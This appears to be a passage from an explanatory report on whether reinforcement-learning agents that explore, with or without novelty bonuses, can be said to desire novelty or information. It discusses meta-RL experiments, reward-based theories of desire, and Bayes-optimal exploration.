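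AdA also seems to have learned a preference that its designers did not intend. In one pair of tasks, the world is the same but the goal is either a black cube on the left or a yellow cube on the right. When given few attempts, AdA did worse when the goal was the yellow cube. Bauer and colleagues suspect that it had acquired a bias toward either black cubes or objects on its left. Either bias would explain the result, since the black cube was on the left in both tasks. AdA overcame the bias when it was given a demonstration.

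### Removing recurrence and memory

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tried to find out what learned exploration depends on. They proposed three conditions: tasks have to recur, the agent has to remember, and training has to credit actions with their later consequences. (Removing the credit for later consequences made little difference in their bandit, a result that matters for the claim about habit.)

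They used a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in it. In Frozen Lake, reaching the goal in t steps earns 1/t points. Each task lasted for a random number of attempts before a new one replaced it. Random behavior scores 0, and an agent that knows the best policy scores 1. The first table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals, as they reduced the average number of attempts per task.

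| Average attempts per task | Trained agent, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Trained agent, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 ± 0.055 | 0.614 ± 0.017 | 0.670 ± 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.509 ± 0.064 | 0.339 ± 0.019 | 0.441 ± 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.325 ± 0.082 | 0.092 ± 0.025 | 0.254 ± 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.043 ± 0.130 | −0.066 ± 0.041 | −0.050 ± 0.004 |

In the second table, tasks last 30 attempts on average and the agent's memory varies. Memory is measured in tokens, each of which is one element of the record of observations, actions and rewards that the network can access.

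| Memory in tokens | Trained agent, bandit | Trained agent, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 ± 0.055 | 0.670 ± 0.074 |
| 256 | 0.792 ± 0.054 | 0.120 ± 0.056 |
| 128 | 0.574 ± 0.062 | 0.047 ± 0.026 |
| 64 | 0.547 ± 0.060 | −0.001 ± 0.033 |
| 32 | −0.052 ± 0.099 | — |

The bandit agent scored somewhat higher with 256 tokens of memory than with 1,024, so more memory did not always help. The Frozen Lake agent needed more memory than the bandit agent, presumably because each attempt takes many steps. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears if tasks stop recurring or the agent can't remember.

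The scores don't establish this, because they measure reward, not exploration. Rentschler and Roberts chose reward as their main measure because an agent that explores should find better strategies and so get more reward. That is reasonable when exploring can increase later reward. But when every task lasts for a single attempt, nothing the agent learns on one attempt can help it on the next. An agent that had stopped exploring and one that kept exploring without benefit could both score about zero in the bandit.

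Their own comparison shows that a measure based on reward can't detect exploration that no longer increases reward. Thompson sampling follows a fixed rule, which doesn't become less exploratory when tasks stop recurring, yet its score fell from 0.614 to about zero, just as the trained agent's did. An agent that immediately forgets what it finds will also score badly, however much it explores. The measure therefore misses the continued exploration we would expect from an agent with a final desire to explore.

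Rentschler and Roberts recorded which squares the agent occupied over ten runs on a single Frozen Lake grid. The agent spent about 9% of its time steps in holes during the first three attempts and 0.2% from the eighth attempt on. It clearly learned something, but it's less clear that it went from a broad search to a narrow path, because it spent 85% of its early steps on two squares, the start and the one below it, and 73% of its later steps on the same two. Some of those steps were spent walking into walls. In some runs the agent found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring, which fits an instrumental desire to explore, although Rentschler and Roberts don't count how often this happened.

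### Other influences during training

None of these agents received a reward for novelty. But the task reward wasn't the only influence on how they came to explore.

Wang and colleagues added an entropy term to the training objective to favor policies that spread their probability over many actions. In the bandit experiments, the term's weight fell from 1 to 0 over training. Early on, it pushed the agent to vary its actions, which made the agent likely to pull the informative eleventh arm often enough to discover its use. But the term treats all the arms alike, so it can't explain why the agent prefers to start with the eleventh. The task reward selected this strategy, which the entropy term had helped the agent find.

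AdA had more help. Its designers found that most tasks drawn at random were too hard or too easy to teach it much, so they used an automatic curriculum. In the main training runs, the curriculum favored tasks with a high temporal-difference error,

|r + γv′ − v|

where v is AdA's estimate of the value of its situation, r the next reward and v′ its estimate one step later. The error is large when things turn out better or worse than AdA's estimate. The designers also tried two scores based on errors in AdA's model of what would happen next, which are closer to the curiosity bonuses of the Atari agents, but they used these only in a comparison.

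The curriculum used only the error from the last attempt at each task. Errors on earlier attempts tend to be higher because AdA is still exploring, and the designers did not want to mistake this for a poor policy. AdA never received the error as a reward, so it was not rewarded for being surprised. The curriculum did determine which tasks AdA practiced, and exploration probably led to reward more often in these than in the pool as a whole. An agent trained on tasks drawn evenly from the same pool did much worse.

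For the first 4 billion of its 100 billion training steps, AdA also learned to match the actions of a smaller teacher network. The teacher had learned to explore by the same procedure, but without a teacher of its own. The largest version of AdA performed poorly when trained without a teacher. AdA's learning algorithm also mixed a uniform policy, which gives all actions equal probability, into its training targets. Like an entropy term, this preserves some randomness.

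Rentschler and Roberts relied on randomness most heavily. During training, their agent learned from recordings of uniformly random behavior rather than choosing its own actions. The recordings already contained the consequences of trying everything. Before each test, they also filled the agent's memory with experience from random actions. The network was Llama 3.2, a pretrained language model with 3 billion parameters, which they adapted to the tasks. Their results show that an agent can learn the value of exploratory actions from reward, but not that it would have found those actions on its own.

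"Task reward alone" therefore accurately describes what the designers rewarded, but it doesn't fully explain how the exploration arose. An agent that still acts randomly at the end of training may do so because of an entropy term rather than a desire for information.

### Language agents

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to language models in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*. Their method, MR-Search, trains models to answer questions using a search engine. On each attempt, the model alternates between reasoning and searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, then gives an answer. The model is then prompted to reflect and try again, and can still see its earlier attempts. Unlike the agents in mazes and bandits, it doesn't see its past rewards, so it has to judge from what it has read whether its answer was right.

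Training scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the average score for the same attempt number in other series of attempts at the same question. The credit for an attempt is the sum of these differences for that attempt and all later ones. Suppose the other series are right half the time on every attempt, and the model answers wrongly once and then correctly twice. The credit for its first attempt is −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 0.5. Training therefore reinforces the first attempt, including its searches, even though the answer was wrong. If each attempt received credit only for its own answer, the first attempt's credit would be −0.5 and training would discourage those searches.

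When Xiao and colleagues removed the credit for later attempts from MR-Search, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model over seven sets of questions fell from 46.0% to 43.8%. They suggest that an attempt can turn up useful information even if its answer is wrong. Search-R1, a comparable system that trains on single attempts, averaged 42.1%. The difference between the two systems was larger with a 3-billion-parameter model, where MR-Search averaged 41.4% and Search-R1 averaged 34.7%. MR-Search also used the search engine more often than Search-R1 did on ASearcher, a harder set of questions.

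In one variant, the model made four attempts and only the last two could earn reward, which resembles deliberately setting attempts aside for exploration. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher but fell on each of the seven other datasets. Xiao and colleagues link the gain to ASearcher's need for longer searches. The model presumably had less to gain from unrewarded preparation on simpler questions. In a few examples they print, the model already had the right answer and kept it on later attempts.

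The origin of exploration is harder to trace in these models than in AdA. Before this training, they had learned from large amounts of text, which presumably includes many accounts of people looking things up, making mistakes and trying again. Reward may have taught the models when to use behavior they had already learned by imitation. The prompt also calls for another attempt, so the models don't make that decision themselves. Xiao and colleagues also mention concurrent work by Jiang and colleagues, who use meta-RL to encourage exploration in language agents that do receive feedback about the true state of their environment.

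Xiao and colleagues leave applying their method to the most capable models for future work. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large general-purpose models increasingly show abilities that once required special training, and that it is hard to say whether these amount to meta-learning without precise definitions and measures. Developers of the leading commercial models also generally don't publish the full set of training tasks and rewards. If such a model explores an unfamiliar game or website skillfully, outsiders usually can't tell whether it learned to do so from rewards for completed tasks, from an exploration bonus, or from text written by people who were exploring.

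## Does a novelty bonus give an agent a basic appetite?

When designers add a novelty bonus to an agent's reward, it is clear why the agent explores but less clear whether it wants novelty. The first of the four claims is that it does, and that this appetite is basic, meaning that it comes directly from the reward system. This claim depends on the reward-based theory of desire, which Timothy Schroeder set out in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014).

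### Desire as a matter of learning

Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains that "reward" here is a technical term for whatever triggers a certain kind of learning, whether or not anyone earned it. The brain's reward system constantly compares incoming reward with expected reward, and the difference is the learning signal. A positive signal strengthens the behavior that led to it, and a negative one weakens it.

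Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back in sync with his partner and sees the partner smile. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, then either the smile or what it signifies is a reward for him. Juan plausibly wants his partner's approval for its own sake, and wants the smile as an instance of that approval.

People keep their desires while they sleep, so a desire lasts longer than any one learning signal. Schroeder therefore identifies a desire with a lasting arrangement in the person that makes any representation of the desired thing contribute to a learning signal. Pober compares this arrangement to a light bulb, which is still there when the light is off.

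Arpaly and Schroeder treat action and pleasure as usual effects of desire, though most people would expect a theory of desire to start from one or the other. Their reasons begin with cases where desire and these effects don't occur together. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. Like the woman who stutters, he has a disposition to act but doesn't seem to want the result. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, who can't move at all but are hopeful on sunny days and despair on cloudy ones. They seem to have desires without any disposition to act.

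The evidence about pleasure comes from an experiment with hospitalized heroin addicts, which Tan describes in *Can machines have desires?*, a thesis that applies Schroeder's theory to computers. The addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get a small dose of morphine, but did not do so for saline. Yet subjects in a separate study rated the same dose of morphine as worthless.

The other reason is that learning seems to explain the other effects of reward. The brain's reward system, which releases dopamine, influences action, pleasure and learning. In severe Parkinson's disease, which destroys much of this system, patients can lose the ability to move voluntarily. Rats with severe damage to the system still seem to enjoy sugar, so its activity is probably a cause of pleasure rather than pleasure itself. Tan compares reward to gold, whose atomic structure explains its color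 and chemical behavior and so makes it gold. Tan argues that the learning signal similarly explains a reward's other effects and so makes it a reward.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory implies that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or being inclined to do anything about the weather. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, but the same implication allows the theory to apply to a program that may feel nothing.

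Critics also doubt that the brain evidence supports such a strong conclusion. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that dopamine signals respond to novelty and uncertainty as well as reward, and that about 14% of the relevant neurons also respond to unpleasant events such as pain. This could mean that mammals have a basic desire for novelty, or that the dopamine signal is a poor guide to desire. The same journal's review of *In Praise of Desire* adds that a person may need dopamine to act on a desire even if the desire is located elsewhere, for instance in a judgment about what would be best. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call the idea that the reward system is the key to desire one of the field's dogmas.

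### The learning signal in the maze

In many artificial agents, the learning signal is the temporal-difference error, which AdA's designers also used to select training tasks:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's value estimates before and after the step. For an agent with a novelty bonus, r includes the bonus.

Suppose the two agents from the first maze are still training, and each enters a new room. The agent with the bonus has not yet learned to expect any reward, so its value estimates before and after entering are both 0. The bonus is 1, so the learning signal, δ, is 1. The agent that earns points only for exits receives nothing for entering, but its value estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 because an exit now seems closer. With γ at 0.9, δ is 0.63 − 0.5, or 0.13. Both agents get a positive learning signal from a new room.

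New rooms produce a positive signal in both agents, but Schroeder's theory requires more than that for a final desire. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' account of *Three Faces of Desire*, the representation must be able to keep sending reward signals whether or not it remains associated with anything else. If the designers removed every exit and continued training, the second agent's value estimates would fall and new rooms would stop producing a positive signal, while the first agent would still receive its bonus for each new room. By this standard, only the first agent has a final desire for novelty. The desire is also basic, because the agent did not acquire it through another desire.

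The timing of the learning signal can be misleading. Pober describes a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in which monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the correct lever when a light blinked. At first their dopamine neurons responded to the juice. After training, they responded to the light instead of the juice, which had become fully predictable. Similarly, an agent that has learned that closed doors hide new rooms may get its positive signal when it sees a door and none when it enters the room. A researcher who recorded only this signal could easily conclude that the agent wanted doors, even though the reward term in the equation still comes from the room.

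Pober takes experiments of this kind to show that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the reward system. A desire has to be able to cause action before the desired thing arrives, and the record of reward received comes too late for that. He therefore identifies desires with states of the reward system that represent expected reward. In one of his examples, Homer buys a candy bar he loved as a child. His mouth waters, but the bar is far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Homer wanted a certain taste, not the bar itself, and falsely believed that the bar would provide it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar.

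The two versions of the theory differ on agents with a novelty bonus at two points. Before training, an agent's reward function already rewards novelty but the agent does not yet expect any reward, so it desires novelty on Arpaly and Schroeder's version but not on Pober's. Later, the bonus for a place may have run out while the agent's value estimate for it is still high. On Pober's version, the agent still wants to go there, as Homer wanted his candy bar. In between, when a trained agent expects a bonus and would receive it, both versions imply that it wants novelty.

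### Does the agent represent novelty?

On Schroeder's theory, a desire for novelty requires a capacity to represent novelty. An agent with a novelty bonus contains a novelty detector, such as a visit counter or a network whose errors are larger for unfamiliar screens. But the detector might just send a number to the learning algorithm without representing novelty.

Schroeder regards the ability to misrepresent as a characteristic feature of representation. Novelty detectors can make errors that at least resemble misrepresentation. A pseudo-count can register a screen as familiar because it resembles others, even though the agent has never seen it. If the detector's job is to register whether a screen is new, this is a mistake. According to teleosemantics, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and Tan uses a theory of this kind to argue that some reinforcement learning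 programs can represent things as rewards. The detector has its function because designers built it to detect novelty. That may be enough for representation, but it is a low standard, since a smoke alarm also has a function and can give a false alarm. Unlike the alarm's output, however, the detector's output drives a learning process.

Schroeder also says that desires get their content from the same representational capacities that serve perception and belief. This condition is harder for some bonus agents to meet. In the agent that Pathak and colleagues trained on Super Mario Bros., the policy chose actions without access to the novelty reading, and the reading affected the policy only by changing its weights. If an experimenter had stopped all learning and falsified the reading in the middle of a game, the agent's next action would have been the same.

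A desire for novelty is more plausible in an agent trained with random network distillation, because one of the agent's networks has to estimate future bonuses from the current screen. To do this well, the network has to distinguish screens that lead to unfamiliar places from screens that don't, although it could still be relying on cues such as doors.

Whether a novelty bonus gives an agent a basic appetite depends largely on what counts as the agent. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, notes that in this field the environment includes everything the agent can't change at will, sometimes even parts of its own body, and that rewards come from the environment. By this convention, the bonus calculation lies outside the agent. But a rat's dopamine system would also lie outside the rat, so we can't use the convention to decide where the animal or the program ends. If the agent is the whole program,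 including its novelty detector, the reward-based theory can apply to it much as it applies to the rat.

What the agent desires is also disputed. Schroeder argues that even hunger is instrumental, because the desire for food comes and goes with appetite and serves standing desires to keep blood sugar and other bodily quantities near fixed levels. The review of *Three Faces of Desire* finds it implausible that a hungry child who reaches for a roll wants this balance for its own sake and the roll only as a means. A similar question arises about whether a bonus agent wants a particular room or novelty itself. A room stops producing a bonus after enough visits, while new rooms still produce one. The agent's standing desire would then be for novelty, and it would want the room only as an instance of novelty, as Juan wants a smile as an instance of approval.

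### Whether reward is what an agent wants

AI safety researchers have raised a different doubt, about whether we can tell what a trained agent wants from its reward at all. Turner's influential essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If designers reward a robot for picking up trash, training strengthens the computations by which the robot recognizes trash, seeks it out and puts it away. Turner concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to primarily value the reward signal itself. He also denies that the reward function states how good outcomes are in a way that would let us read the trained agent's values off it.

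Turner's conclusion about the signal is compatible with the reward-based theory. On that theory, the learning signal is part of what makes it true that Juan wants approval, but he need not want the signal itself. Likewise, the agent with a bonus would want new rooms, not the number it receives for them. Suppose its maze contained a button that set the bonus to its maximum without revealing anything new. An agent that had never pressed the button would have no particular reason to seek it, even if pressing it would produce a larger bonus than entering any room.

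The conflict is over whether a reward function shows what the agent values. Suppose every new room in training lay behind a closed door. Designers then place the trained agent in a maze where closed doors lead to familiar rooms and open doors lead to new ones, and the agent goes to the closed doors. On Turner's view, it would be natural to say that training has produced an agent that seeks closed doors. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that the agent wants novelty and is mistaken about where to find it. Pober offers a similar reply on their behalf in the case of Homer. The bonus will gradually correct the mistake only if training continues.

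Turner's description explains what the agent does now, while Arpaly and Schroeder's identifies the standard by which further training would correct it. People usually expect a desire both to produce behavior and to set the standard for correcting it. In people, a single reward system may well do both, but in this agent different parts of the program handle each.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and considers reward to be the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms these are. The agent's design matters, because some agents use a model of their environment to predict the consequences of several actions and then choose the action with the most predicted reward. If the model predicts the novelty bonus and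 the agent uses it to compare plans, the bonus directly affects the agent's choice as well as its training. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that agents that search ahead with a model can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The case is much weaker for an agent whose network maps images straight to actions.

Agent57 falls in between. It has no model to plan with, but it chooses actions by adding an estimate of future bonus to an estimate of future task reward. A higher estimate of future bonus can therefore immediately change what it does. Pober's version of the theory fits this agent well because the expectation of reward also drives its actions.

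### Reward as evidence about value

Both sides of this dispute tend to assume that reward provides the simple signals from which an agent can learn and is also what the agent ultimately tries to achieve. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, presented at a symposium in May 2026, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argued that theories of reward expect one thing to play both roles. A single number does so in standard artificial agents, but de Font-Reaulx thinks that different things play these roles in natural agents.

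On this proposal, a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity called basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and pursue. De Font-Reaulx compares this process to vision. Light on the retina helps the brain estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the light. Similarly, the sweetness of a donut is evidence that eating it has value. A person who wants the donut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, without receiving any new reward signal.

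In the usual setup, the reward r both trains the agent and defines what it should maximize. De Font-Reaulx gives the second role to a function u, which depends on a parameter θ that the agent can't observe. The agent receives signals that depend on θ and estimates value from them. The ordinary temporal-difference rule can still find the correct values if the signals are right on average and the agent can store a separate estimate for each state. If the signals are systematically wrong, as when sweetness is the signal but healthy eating has basic value, the estimates will not converge on the correct values.

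An evidentialist agent with a novelty bonus would treat the bonus as a sign that new places are worth visiting. If it learned that the sign was misleading, it could discount the bonus, as people discount an optical illusion once they understand it. The Atari agents can't do this because their algorithms don't estimate any hidden quantity that the bonus could be a sign of, so evidentialism doesn't undermine the claim about them. It would be a reason not to assume that human curiosity works the same way.

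De Font-Reaulx draws a more radical conclusion: "Nothing has terminal or instrumental value full stop." (A terminal value is the object of what this report calls a final desire.) On this view, every motivational state tracks expected basic value. If that is right, it would be a mistake to ask whether any agent of this kind wants novelty finally or instrumentally.

The mathematics seems to leave room for the distinction, however, because it still separates the basic value of a step from the long-run value of the steps that may follow. An agent might estimate that entering a new room has basic value, or that the room only leads to something that does. The agent could revise either estimate, but the two would still differ. On the last step of its life, an agent with the first estimate would enter a new room, while one with only the second would have no reason to.

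### When the bonus has stopped teaching

Designers commonly freeze an agent's weights after training. The agent may go on exploring as before, but rewards no longer change it. If the designers have also deleted the code that calculated the bonus, the agent seems, on Schroeder's theory, to have lost its desire for novelty, because nothing in it is still arranged to turn a representation of novelty into a learning signal. Merely pausing the learning algorithm would be different, because the arrangement would still be there, as it is in a person under anesthesia.

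The theory implies, oddly, that deleting a few lines of code can remove a desire without changing anything the agent does. The Mario agent, for example, had its policy frozen and received no bonus, yet it traveled farther through the third level than an agent trained there from scratch. Defenders of the theory can reply that this was only the remaining effect of an earlier desire, much as a retired soldier may still wake at five.

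But the argument for the theory is weaker here. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the reward system because, in people, that system causes both learning and action. When Parkinson's disease destroys it, people can lose voluntary movement. A frozen agent continues to act after learning has stopped, so the learning signal causes its behavior only in the sense that it once shaped the weights.

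Pober's version may preserve something more, because an agent such as Agent57 still estimates future bonuses when its weights are frozen, and the estimates still guide its choices. But Pober also defines the standing desire by its role in producing learning signals, so the frozen agent meets only part of his definition. The agent's history might also matter. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske to argue that reinforcement learning is the kind of process that gives rise to goals. If an agent's goals depend on the process that shaped it, freezing its weights need not remove them.

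MetaCURE (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains one policy to explore an unfamiliar task and another to perform it. The exploration policy receives a bonus for information about which task it faces. To calculate the bonus, the method compares two predictions of what will happen next, only one of which uses the identity of the task. The bonus is high when knowing the task improves the prediction, because the outcome then helps to tell one task from another. A screen of random static would earn no bonus, because knowing the task would not help to predict it.

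The researchers can supply the identity of each task in training, but in a new task the agent has to discover it. The bonus is therefore unavailable at exactly the time when the exploration policy does its work. Considered by itself, this policy was trained to seek information, and on the reward-based theory it had a basic desire for it during training. In a new task, there is neither a bonus nor a learning signal to sustain that desire. The complete system also uses the information to perform the task, which makes the search look instrumental. The answer changes with whether one asks about the policy or the system, and with whether one asks during training or afterward. (A frozen network might also carry a reward signal of its own within its memory, a possibility that matters for agents that learned to explore from task reward.)

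### A useful origin

Designers add a novelty bonus because it helps agents find task reward, and animals are presumably curious because curiosity helped their ancestors survive. The desire for novelty might therefore seem instrumental. Several research groups have built this relationship into their experiments by letting a search process choose the reward function according to how well it serves some other end.

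Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best reward function as

r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h)

where h is the whole life history of an agent that learns from r, F is a measure of its fitness, and the average is over the environments in which it might live. The agent learns only from r. F serves to compare reward functions and is never a signal to the agent.

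In one of their experiments, a simulated creature lived on a grid with two boxes, and its fitness rose only when it ate. In one version, the boxes contained no food until the second half of the creature's life. The researchers searched a large set of reward functions and found that the best one rewarded the creature for opening boxes as well as for eating. Creatures with this reward function learned to open boxes while they were still empty, so they could eat the food as soon as it appeared.

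Opening the boxes was useful to whoever selected the reward function. But during the first half of its life, the creature had never found food in a box and had no basis for expecting any, so it can't have been opening them to get food. If it wanted anything, it wanted the boxes open, and on the reward-based theory it wanted this for its own sake.

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced the search over a fixed set with a neural network that produces the rewards. An agent starts each life with an untrained policy and learns only from the network's rewards. An outer loop adjusts the reward network to increase the task reward that agents collect over a lifetime. In one environment, the agent had to find an invisible goal among several rooms. The goal stayed in one place during a life but moved between lives. The network learned to reward agents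 for visiting new places until they found the goal, and then for returning to it.

An agent like this would complicate the test that distinguished the two kinds of commuter. It stops exploring once exploration no longer serves the task. This could be because its desire to explore is instrumental, or it may be only because its reward function no longer rewards visiting new places. To find out which, an experimenter would have to keep rewarding the agent for visiting new places after it had found the goal, and see whether it kept exploring.

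Zheng and colleagues also found that their learned rewards still worked for agents with different actions or a different learning algorithm. A learned policy like RL²'s would not transfer this way, because it specifies actions directly. The reward network encoded what was worth reaching, and each agent learned how to reach it.

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning Curiosity Algorithms*, searched for short computer programs that generate a bonus. They first scored tens of thousands of programs by how many different squares an agent visited in a simple grid world, then tried the best ones in other environments, including simulated walking robots. Some did about as well as bonuses designed by people, or better.

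One of the successful programs trained a network to predict the agent's action from its current state, and gave a bonus when the predicted actions for two successive states were very different. Agents with this bonus explored widely, although it did not measure novelty directly. On the reward-based theory, their basic desire would be to move between places that call for different actions. The designers selected the program because it led agents to new squares, but that doesn't mean the agents want new squares, because a bonus gives an agent a basic appetite for novelty only if it rewards novelty itself.

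The useful origin of a desire therefore does not show that the desire is instrumental. An instrumental desire depends on what the agent itself expects the desired thing to bring about, and neither Singh's creatures nor Alet's agents had access to the purposes for which someone chose their rewards. Similarly, evolution may have favored a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, but people also enjoy sweeteners that they know provide almost none.

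The answer may change if the process that selects rewards is part of the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada says the reward function sets what an agent seeks for its own sake, and considers an agent that uses a higher-order reward function to choose among several others. The higher-order function is then the fixed starting point. If such an agent kept its reward for novelty only while novelty served the higher-order reward, its interest in novelty would be instrumental in at least one respect. Agent57 comes close to this design because it has many novelty-seeking policies and chooses among all its policies mainly by the task reward they have recently earned.

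## The case that learned exploration is an instrumental desire

An agent rewarded only for its task may explore for the sake of that reward. If it wants as much reward as possible but doesn't know everything about the task, it will sometimes do best to gather information first. It should explore when, and only when, the information raises its expected return by more than exploring lowers it. If a trained agent follows this rule, its uncertainty and its pursuit of task reward explain all of its exploration, so we don't need to suppose that it also wants information for its own sake.

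The theory of meta-RL gives a reason to expect trained agents to follow the rule. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), meta-training agents with memory eventually makes them Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with accurate probabilities for the tasks it might face, updates them on everything it observes, and acts to maximize its average return. Nobody has to program this strategy, because it is the solution to the outer loop's optimization problem.

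### What a hint is worth

The bandit described earlier, in which a low-paying arm reveals which of ten others pays 5 points instead of 1, shows how the rule works. Suppose the agent has five pulls and they all count equally. If it pulls the informative arm first, it gets 0.55 points on average and then 5 points on each of the remaining pulls:

0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55

Alternatively, it could try ordinary arms until it finds the target and then stay with it. It has a one in ten chance of having found the target by the first pull, two in ten by the second, and so on. Its average payouts on the five pulls are then

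1.4 + 1.8 + 2.2 + 2.6 + 3.0 = 11.0

The same calculation for shorter tasks shows when the hint stops being worth its price.

| Pulls in the task | Informative arm first | Ordinary arms until the target turns up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.55 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 15.55 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 10.55 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.4 |

With one pull left, an agent that wants only points should ignore the informative arm, because it could not use what it learned. An agent that wanted the hint for its own sake would still pull that arm if it valued the hint at more than 0.85 points.

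Wang and colleagues trained their agent with a discount factor of 0.8, which reduces the advantage of the informative arm but leaves it well ahead, with an expected discounted reward of about 12.4 to 6.8. The agent started with that arm, as the instrumental claim predicts. But every task had five pulls, so the agent never had to choose with only one pull left and the target still unknown. The experiment confirms that the agent sought information when doing so increased its expected reward, but it didn't test whether the agent would skip the informative arm once the information could no longer help.

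### Counting knowledge as part of the state

In the bandit, nothing changes between pulls except what the agent knows and how many pulls it has left. The usual description of a task, called a Markov decision process, lists the possible states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It has no place for the agent's knowledge. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process adds it by making each state a pair,

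⟨s, h⟩

where s is the physical situation and h is the whole history of what the agent has observed, done and received. The agent begins with a probability for each task it might be in and revises these probabilities as h grows. The reward for an action is the average reward under the revised probabilities. Looking into a side passage and walking back then takes the agent to a new state, even though it is standing where it started.

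In this framework, a way of learning is a policy, because it determines what to do after every possible history. The best such policy is the Bayes-optimal one. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, illustrate it with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed gives 21 points per step. The caterpillar can also crawl to a nearby bush, which loses it 5 points. There is a one in ten chance that the bush gives 150 points per step, and otherwise it gives nothing. The caterpillar can find out only by going there and trying to eat.

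With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 21/(1 − 0.95), or 420. Going to look is worth

−5 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374) ≈ 600

where 3,000 is the value of eating at a good bush forever, and 374 is the value of finding the bush empty and returning to the weed. So the caterpillar should go, although it will probably find nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 42 and going only about 14, so it should stay and never learn what the bush contains. The caterpillar is equally ignorant in both cases. Only the importance of later meals has changed.

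Many common learning algorithms would still choose the weed even with the higher discount factor. Lidayan and colleagues model them as choosing the best single plan under their current beliefs, as if those beliefs would never change. Going to the bush and staying there whatever it contains is worth only 280, so eating the weed looks best. Going to look and then deciding is worth 600, but the algorithm doesn't evaluate that plan. Lidayan and colleagues argue that novelty bonuses are popular because they compensate for this omission.

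An exploration bonus helps a learner that can't take its own future learning into account. Meta-RL rewards the whole sequence of looking, learning and using what was learned, so in principle an agent can learn to explore well without a bonus or anything that serves the same function. This strengthens the claim that learned exploration is an instrumental desire.

A Bayes-optimal agent is also neutral about uncertainty itself. It acts in new situations as if it knew the probabilities, and it considers only the average return, not its variance. People, by contrast, tend to avoid options whose probabilities they don't know. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* reports that modified meta-training produced agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge. The neutrality therefore comes from training on average return, and agents trained on task reward with a different objective need not have it.

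### Value of information and value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a state ⟨s, h⟩ into two parts. The value of opportunity is the return that an optimal agent could expect from the physical situation s if it knew only what it knew at the start, when its history was h₀. The value of information is the rest:

value of information = V\*(⟨s, h⟩) − V\*(⟨s, h₀⟩)

where V\* is the value of a state to an optimal agent. Suppose the agent in the bandit has pulled the informative arm and has four pulls left. It can expect 20 points. Without the hint it could expect 15.55, because it would start by pulling the informative arm. The information is therefore worth 4.45 points. It is worth the same with three or two pulls left, since an agent without it could still buy it for one pull. With one pull left it is worth 5 − 1.4, or 3.6, and with none left it is worth nothing.

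This definition can assign a negative value to bad news. A caterpillar that has returned from an empty bush can expect 420 points, down from 600 at the start, so its information is worth −180. It was still right to go. An agent deciding whether to find something out has to average over what it might find. If the caterpillar could see into the bush from the weed without giving anything up, the look would be worth about 62 points on average. For an optimal agent, information that it can get without giving anything up never has a negative value on average, although any particular discovery may be disappointing.

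On this account, information has no value if it cannot improve any later decision, however surprising it is. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of an agent watching television. The agent's history may contain more information afterward, but that information has no value if it can't help the agent get a higher return.

### Comparing trained agents with optimal ones

The theory concerns agents that training has fully optimized. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested how close real networks come to the optimal strategy on 14 simple tasks where that strategy can be calculated. In ten of the tasks, the network only had to predict the next observation. The other four were two-armed bandits with 20 pulls, in which the agent had to balance exploring against exploiting.

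Several strategies can be equally good in a bandit, so the researchers compared the agents' total rewards instead of their individual choices. After training, the networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents. Networks that started with different random weights behaved differently early in training but later converged on the optimal behavior.

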